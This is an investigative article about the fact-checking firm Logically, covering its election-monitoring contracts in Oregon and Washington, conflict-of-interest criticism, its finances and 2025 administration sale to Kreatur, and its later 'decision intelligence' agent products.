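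In 2023 Oregon invited bids for the Secretary of State's *MDM (Misinformation, Disinformation, and Mal-information) Analysis Platform Services*. According to the public tender site BidNet Direct, the state wanted early warning of such material, advice on promoting accurate information and help to "counter the erosion of trust in public institutions and election systems". Whole Community News' *Oregon preps for 2024 election misinformation* described a simpler purpose, alerting officials in time to publish corrections with links to accurate information.

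Ed Diehl, a Republican state representative, organised a protest letter that 20 representatives and seven senators signed. In *Fighting for Your Right to Free Speech*, he objected that the Secretary of State would decide what counted as misinformation and that Logically would urge platforms to suppress users. He added that any party in power could abuse such a tool. He later told Fang that the company flagged true information as false and treated legitimate dissent as a threat.

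The Secretary of State's office replied that it had "no authority, ability, or desire to censor speech". Diehl pointed to the 2022 proposal, in which Logically promised "unlimited takedown attempts", offered to let the office "flag for removal" problematic content and claimed "preferred status" with the platforms. He was right about what Logically offered, but the proposal does not show whether Oregon ever used the option.

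Accounts also differ on whether Oregon signed a contract in 2023. GovTech and DiCarlo both wrote in December that it had. But in November the office had told KBND, an Oregon radio station, that it had signed nothing and was talking to several companies, including a UK firm. Diehl corrected his own letter to say the same, adding that the state had already hired the company for a pilot in 2022. The December reports probably confused the pilot with a new contract.

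### Washington

Washington state signed a contract with Logically. According to a copy that GovTech describes, the state agreed to pay $272,838 for work from June 2023 until after the 2024 election. It did not invite competing bids. A community college handled the paperwork for a 15% fee and said its type of contract was exempt from the bidding rules.

Secretary of State Steve Hobbs, a Democrat, said his office wanted to know which false stories were spreading so that it could answer them publicly. Logically was also to report threats to election officials' lives. The Seattle Times' *Guest Editorial* (2023) supported the contract, citing the fentanyl-laced letters that election offices had recently received.

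The state Republican chair, Jim Walsh, found some of his posts in the alerts and called the work political surveillance. His party complained to the state's Executive Ethics Board, which declined to investigate. Brunner explained that the board's staff did not think the board was the right place for such a broad complaint. The decision did not settle whether the monitoring was constitutional.

Logically went on to flag accurate journalism. The Center Square's *Washington Secretary of State's misinformation program flags factual stories on noncitizens* showed that in June and July 2024 Logically reported on two stories about voting by non-citizens, which their publisher had drawn from public records. Logically warned that one of them could lead people to call for "stricter voter registration laws". Earlier, when people commented on a test of voting machines, it had warned of calls for hand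 counting. People in a democracy are entitled to make both demands, and Logically's analysts were wrong to list them as harms.

"A narrative can be true or untrue," state spokesman Derrick Nunnally said of the alerts, in a statement Daviscourt printed in *WA Secretary of State weaponizes AI to conduct surveillance of journalists, citizens*, an article hostile to the programme. He said that appearing in an alert did not make someone a threat, and that neither the office nor Logically had used the reports to seek censorship or action against any user. The office had by then received more than 60 such discussions and used them to write its own messages.

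If that is accurate, Washington's programme went no further than flagging posts. Aaron Terr of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, told The Center Square that monitoring public posts does not in itself violate the First Amendment, even if it has "a creepy authoritarian vibe". In his view, the legal question is what officials do next, and responding with their own speech is less worrying than pressuring a platform.

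### Serving governments and platforms

Logically told the Telegraph that it did not pass the evidence it gathered for the UK government to Facebook. This answers the most direct conflict-of-interest charge, that a minister's complaint would lead to a "false" rating. But Logically's interest in keeping its government clients happy could still have influenced its fact-checks, even if it shared no evidence.

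In one of Fang's examples, Logically's fact-checkers objected to a report in the Daily Sceptic, a British website critical of pandemic policy, that 71% of Covid hospital patients were vaccinated. They accepted the figure but called the article misleading because it implied that vaccines did not work. They had good reason to add context, because when most people are vaccinated, many patients will be too, even if the vaccine works well. The site's editor, Will Jones, replied that he had never said vaccines were ineffective and had been correcting a Guardian article that blamed the unvaccinated. He accused Logically of defending a consensus "set by the people who pay Logically for their services". The fact-check doesn't prove his accusation, because independent fact-checkers could have made the same judgement.

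In the other, more troubling example, Logically worked for Canadian law enforcement in 2022 on the "Freedom Convoy", a truckers' protest against Covid rules. Murphy and another senior employee also commented on the protest in the Financial Times and Vice. Neither outlet told readers about the police work, so readers took a police contractor's staff for outside experts. Fang does not establish whether Logically had told the reporters.

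Jain responded by moving the fact-checkers into a separate business, Logically Facts, in April 2023. Before then, the same company had reported Covid posts to the British government and rated posts for Facebook, and the fact-checkers kept the same owner after the split. The IFCN's rules, which Joseph applied to Logically in 2022, permit state funding if the state does not control the fact-checks and the organisation explains how it prevents influence. Separate management makes interference less likely, but outsiders would need to compare the government reports with the ratings to know whether it worked.

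In early 2025 Jain gave evidence to a House of Commons committee. He said openly, according to the UK Parliament transcript, that Logically belonged to Meta's and TikTok's fact-checking programmes. He then recommended that the UK require platforms to run similar programmes, which would have helped his business at a time when Meta was moving away from professional fact-checkers. The MPs did not ask him whether working for both governments and platforms created a conflict. When the chair asked whether governments should decide what is harmful, he called it "a really challenging question". He said the UK was the least prescriptive of the governments Logically worked with, and that it could be slightly more prescriptive.

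He also proposed looking for accounts that coordinate maliciously, instead of judging what they say. This would be an improvement on logging a statistician's tweet. But Jain meant to include real people as well as bots, and someone would still have to distinguish malicious campaigns from ordinary ones, such as a petition against vaccine passports.

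## The 2025 insolvency and Jain's work since

Logically was still expanding less than a year before its insolvency. In August 2024 it bought the Barcelona company Insikt AI to strengthen its research and development. In its March 2025 report under the EU's code of practice on disinformation, Logically called 2024 "a monumental year" for its growth. The next month it announced a partnership with the American data company Databricks, aimed at governments and businesses that wanted to anticipate "online narrative risks", according to BusinessCloud.

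Logically's finances had been weak for some time. The last accounts it filed at Companies House cover the year to 30 July 2023, which began just after the $24 million funding round. That year its cash fell from about £7.8 million to £3,000, while its staff grew from 51 to 82. Its liabilities rose from £2.2 million to £9.2 million, and by the end of the year it owed £3.7 million more than it owned. These figures seem to leave out the foreign subsidiaries, since Logically had about 200 staff in all, and some of the debt may have been loans from investors willing to wait for repayment. Even so, with so little cash and 82 staff to pay, the company would have needed new money quickly.

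Companies House filings show that Logically issued new shares in August 2023, February 2024 and May 2024. The last two issues had the same face value, £39,114, so they were probably instalments of one investment, though face value does not show how much the investors paid. Logically also registered two charges, in November 2023 and January 2024. A charge gives a lender a claim on a company's assets.

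In October 2024 Melody AI Limited replaced Jain as Logically's registered controller. According to the directory entry *MELODY AI LIMITED*, the new controller dated from December 2023 and had its address at the same Brighouse mill as Logically. It was probably a holding company, and Jain may have kept control through it.

Logically laid off staff in February 2025. Sifted, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that about 40 employees lost their jobs, a fifth of the workforce. A spokesperson attributed the layoffs to new senior managers and a move to "a more product-led business". Given the company's accounts, a shortage of money was very probably the main reason, though a company that sells software does need fewer analysts than one that sells reports.

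### The sale to Kreatur

Robert Ferne and Jeremy Karr of the insolvency firm Begbies Traynor became Logically's administrators on 27 June 2025, according to The London Gazette. In early July, UKTN's *AI fact-checker Logically sold off in administration deal* reported that Kreatur Ltd had bought the company's "core technology, brand, and key assets" in a pre-pack administration.

In an ordinary administration, the administrators keep the insolvent company going while they look for a buyer. In a pre-pack, the company and its future administrators agree the sale in advance, and the administrators complete it when they take office or soon after. The buyer takes the parts it wants, and the debts stay with the old company. The administrators then distribute the money from the sale in an order set by law, with secured lenders near the front, ordinary suppliers well behind them and shareholders last.

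Speed matters when selling a software business, because customers and engineers tend to leave once they hear of an insolvency. But creditors usually learn of a pre-pack after it has happened, too late to find out whether someone else would have paid more. They have more reason to worry when the buyer is an insider, and Kreatur's head, Ashwin Kumaraswamy, had been a director of Logically and an early investor in it.

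Under Britain's Administration (Restrictions on Disposal etc. to Connected Persons) Regulations 2021, administrators who sell most of a company to a connected buyer within eight weeks need either the creditors' approval or an independent evaluator's written opinion on whether the price and terms are reasonable. Kumaraswamy's past seat on the board very probably made Kreatur a connected buyer. Administrators must file any such opinion at Companies House with their proposals, which explain their plans to creditors. Logically's administrators filed their proposals on 5 August 2025, together with a statement of affairs, which lists what a company owns and owes.

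Neither UKTN nor BusinessCloud gives a price. The filing history shows that the proposals took effect on 15 August by "deemed approval", without a vote. This usually happens when administrators expect ordinary creditors to receive nothing, or only a small share that the law reserves for them, and too few creditors ask for a vote. Shareholders are paid only after creditors, so the investors who had put nearly £30 million into Logically very probably lost it. The administrators filed a progress report in January 2026, when the case was still open.

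A spokesperson told UKTN that the sale preserved "over 50 full-time roles". Sifted's *Fact-checker Logically files for administration after losing TikTok and Meta contracts* (2025) gives almost the same statement, but with "over 40". Either number is roughly a third or less of the about 160 people who remained after the February layoffs, though some of the others may have worked for subsidiaries outside the sale.

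Kreatur dates from February 2020, so Kumaraswamy did not set it up for this purchase. Its office is in Reading, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for KREATUR LIMITED*. In late 2024 Companies House still listed its business as "other service activities". Kreatur apparently switched to data processing, Logically's category, in its annual statement of January 2025, five months before the administration. The category is too broad to show that anyone was already planning the purchase.

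### Why the company failed

According to Sifted and UKTN, The Times reported that Logically had struggled after losing its contracts with Meta and TikTok, which had both stopped working with it for "commercial reasons". That phrase could mean anything from a dispute over fees to a change of policy. Jain had told MPs earlier in 2025 that Logically belonged to both companies' fact-checking programmes, so it probably lost the contracts in the first half of that year.

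Sifted linked the losses to a political backlash against fact-checking in the name of free speech. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that in January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg accused fact-checkers of political bias and said Meta would drop its programme, "starting in the United States". But Logically's partnership with Facebook was for the UK. Meta emailed its Indian partners that day to say the change would have "no impact" on fact-checking outside the US or on 2025 contracts, according to Hindustan Times' *Factcheckers Face a Limbo After Metas Policy Shift*. Those contracts let Meta leave with a month's notice. One fact-checker, quoted on the magazine site Magzter, said Meta's assurance meant nothing because it was ending its American contracts in March, nine or ten months early.

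That sceptic was right about the risk, but most of Meta's foreign partners kept their places in 2025. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* surveyed 141 organisations in 71 countries. The share taking part in Meta's programme fell only from 61.4% to 56.2%, and the share working with TikTok rose slightly, from 12.9% to 14.6%. Only 18.2% had lost any partnership or funding deal with a technology platform, whereas Logically lost two. Zuckerberg's decision about the US therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

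The same survey suggests another possibility, that platforms kept many of their fact-checkers but paid them less. On average, TikTok supplied 11.9% of the organisations' income in 2024 and 5.1% in 2025, and Meta's share fell from 45.5% to 34.3%. A team of five might survive a cut in fees that left Logically, with its much larger wage bill, losing money on every check. This would fit the phrase "commercial reasons", although nobody has published the terms of either contract.

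Other fact-checkers were also in financial trouble. In the survey, 45.3% reported falling revenue and 38.3% had cut staff. Two-thirds called their finances vulnerable, but only 8.8% said they were in crisis. The survey went to current members of the network, so it misses organisations that had already closed or left. *The future of fact-checking in the algorithmic society* (Stremlau, Mota and Gonzalez, 2026) describes a financial crisis "at least in the United States".

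A source gave the Times of India a different account, which BusinessCloud repeated. The source said that fact-checking for platforms "was not an attractive business" and that Logically was gradually winding it up to concentrate on companies and governments. The staff figures are consistent with this, since fact-checkers had shrunk to about a sixth of the workforce by 2022. But in March 2025 Logically was still advertising one of the world's largest fact-checking teams, and Jain was urging MPs to make platforms run programmes like the ones that paid Logically. He may well have wanted to give up the platform work eventually. But a planned exit does not usually end in insolvency, so the plan either came too late or depended on new customers who did not arrive in time.

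In *The decline of the fact checkers is something to celebrate*, an opinion piece hostile to the whole profession, West reports that former employees blamed "strategic errors" but does not say what the errors were. The obvious candidates are hiring faster than the money came in and buying another company a year after the cash had run out.

### Work for governments in India

Logically's work for the government of Karnataka, the state where Jain was born, was also open to criticism, though West does not mention it. In 2024 the state chose four firms, including Logically's Indian subsidiary, Logically Infomedia, for a new unit to tackle false information online. Inc42's *Karnataka Govt’s Fact Checking Unit To Fight Fake News, Misinformation Kicks Off* reported that each firm would check up to 100 cases a month at 5,000 rupees per case. Logically was also to build a web portal for the public.

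At full volume the checks would have earned Logically about 500,000 rupees a month (a little under £5,000), too little to cause the company's collapse or prevent it. Any damage would have been to its reputation for independence, because the firms at first sent their findings to officials, who planned to publish them later, and the Congress party, which ran the state, was about to contest a national election. Logically Facts itself reported that the Editors Guild of India was concerned about the unit.

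Logically also offered Indian states a broader election service, which included tracking people who write hate speech, finding undeclared political advertisements and trying to "de-anonymize bad actors". Logically said on the service's page that it stayed neutral by "engaging only with constitutional bodies", and named the Election Commission of India and the government of Karnataka. The commission is meant to be independent of political parties, but a state government is run by one, so working for it does little to prove neutrality.

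There is no good evidence that Logically lost its Meta or TikTok contract because of this work. A year after the Karnataka unit started, Logically still cited its accreditation by the International Fact-Checking Network, which would have required it to meet the network's rules on state funding.

Logically's accounts show that it owed more than it owned almost a year and a half before Zuckerberg's announcement. Losing the platform contracts probably caused its collapse, but a company with reserves could have survived long enough to replace them.

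### Jain's position after the sale

In early 2026 Jain was still listed as a director and the secretary of the old company, although the administrators controlled it. Company records also link him to RTL Investments Limited, an active British company.

His title at the new business is less clear. Net Influencer's *How Logically AI Is Turning Narrative Intelligence Into A Decision Layer*, an interview available by June 2026, calls him the founder but doesn't give his current post. He says "we" when discussing the firm's products, customers and plans, so he evidently still works there, quite possibly as chief executive.

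Logically's *LLMs.txt* (2026), a statement of facts it wrote for AI assistants, names Kreatur as the company's parent. Sifted describes Kumaraswamy as Kreatur's owner, while BusinessCloud and UKTN say only that he runs it. None of these sources mentions Jain having a stake. If he has none, he has gone from controlling Logically to working for one of its former investors.

### "Decision intelligence" and PRISMα

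Jain now calls Logically a "decision intelligence platform". It still groups public posts and articles into narratives, but it now also simulates what might happen if the client responded in different ways, such as by issuing a public statement or approaching influencers. Fact-checking has become a small part of the platform. "Truthiness is important, but it's just one dimension," Jain told Net Influencer, and the company's list of products in April 2026 contained no fact-checking service.

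Logically Intelligence remains the dashboard for specialists. The second product, PRISMα, is a set of agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Jain said people were "a bit sick of another dashboard tool", so the agents work inside apps that clients already use, such as Slack and Gmail. They can use a client's internal data as well as public posts, and can recommend what to do. Logically sets up PRISMα for each client through a trial of 30 to 90 days.

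Net Influencer, which covers the business of online creators, presents companies and brands as Logically's main market. In its own statement, Logically says it builds the platform primarily for government work, including defence and national security. Jain may have adapted his pitch to Net Influencer's readers. Logically also says in the statement that Logically Intelligence does not collect from closed groups, encrypted chats or the dark web "by default". That is narrower than its offer in the British government's catalogue, though "by default" allows exceptions.

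His main example is a listed cybersecurity company that had a major outage. More than two million negative messages appeared within 24 hours. Logically narrowed these to about 200,000 that it "assessed as harmful", then sorted those into 37 narratives and instances of coordinated or authentic behaviour. Some messages came from angry customers and others from fake accounts trying to push down the share price. Jain's advice was to be open with the customers and not to overreact to the bots.

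All these figures are Jain's, and he did not name the client. The advice is sensible, and nobody can read two million messages in a day. But the first step discarded nine in ten messages, and he did not explain how the software decided which were harmful. The messages it kept included genuine complaints, so "harmful" seems to have meant harmful to the client, whether or not the message was true. Logically had taken a similar approach for election officials. The second step matters more to the public, because a company that mistakes real customers for bots will ignore people it has let down.

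Jain said the simulation software can run thousands of possibilities and show which are more likely, but "we're not claiming to have built a future-predicting machine." His claim can be tested by checking whether about 70 of every 100 outcomes given a 70% chance happen. Testing the software's comparisons of possible responses is harder, because a client can choose only one and never sees what the others would have done. Jain gave Net Influencer no results from either kind of test.

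### The $1,000 campaign

Jain argues that demand for this service is growing because generative AI has made false campaigns cheap. He told Net Influencer that anyone could run one "for as little as $1,000" and significantly damage a company's brand or share price. He said Logically had begun to see coordinated attacks on listed companies and pump-and-dump schemes, in which people talk up a share they own and then sell it. He added that some platforms had meanwhile cut their trust and safety budgets by more than half.

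Logically had been warning about generative AI for some time. On its page for Indian elections, the company said the technology had "fueled political disinformation" through deepfakes and altered audio, and by March 2025 it belonged to the EU code's working group on the subject. These show the company's concern but don't measure what a campaign costs or achieves.

Research on persuasion gives the best support for part of his claim. In July 2026, Glyn Moody described in Techdirt four experiments with 18,978 conversations, in which AI systems competed against ordinary people, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their subjects, prepared in advance and stood to win £1,000. People also gave more of their own money to charity when the AI systems tried to persuade them than when the canvassers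 did.

So a campaigner no longer needs skilled writers, and $1,000 buys a great deal of machine-written text. But the people in those experiments had agreed to a conversation. Someone attacking a company must first get strangers to notice posts from accounts that the platform does not quickly remove. The experiments did not measure what that costs.

The effect on share prices is also plausible, since someone betting against a share can profit from a fall that lasts only minutes. In April 2013, long before generative AI, a false tweet about explosions at the White House briefly sent American shares down. It worked because hackers had posted it from the Associated Press's account, and cheap text does not have that credibility. Jain, who sells protection against such attacks, did not name a case in which a $1,000 campaign moved a price.
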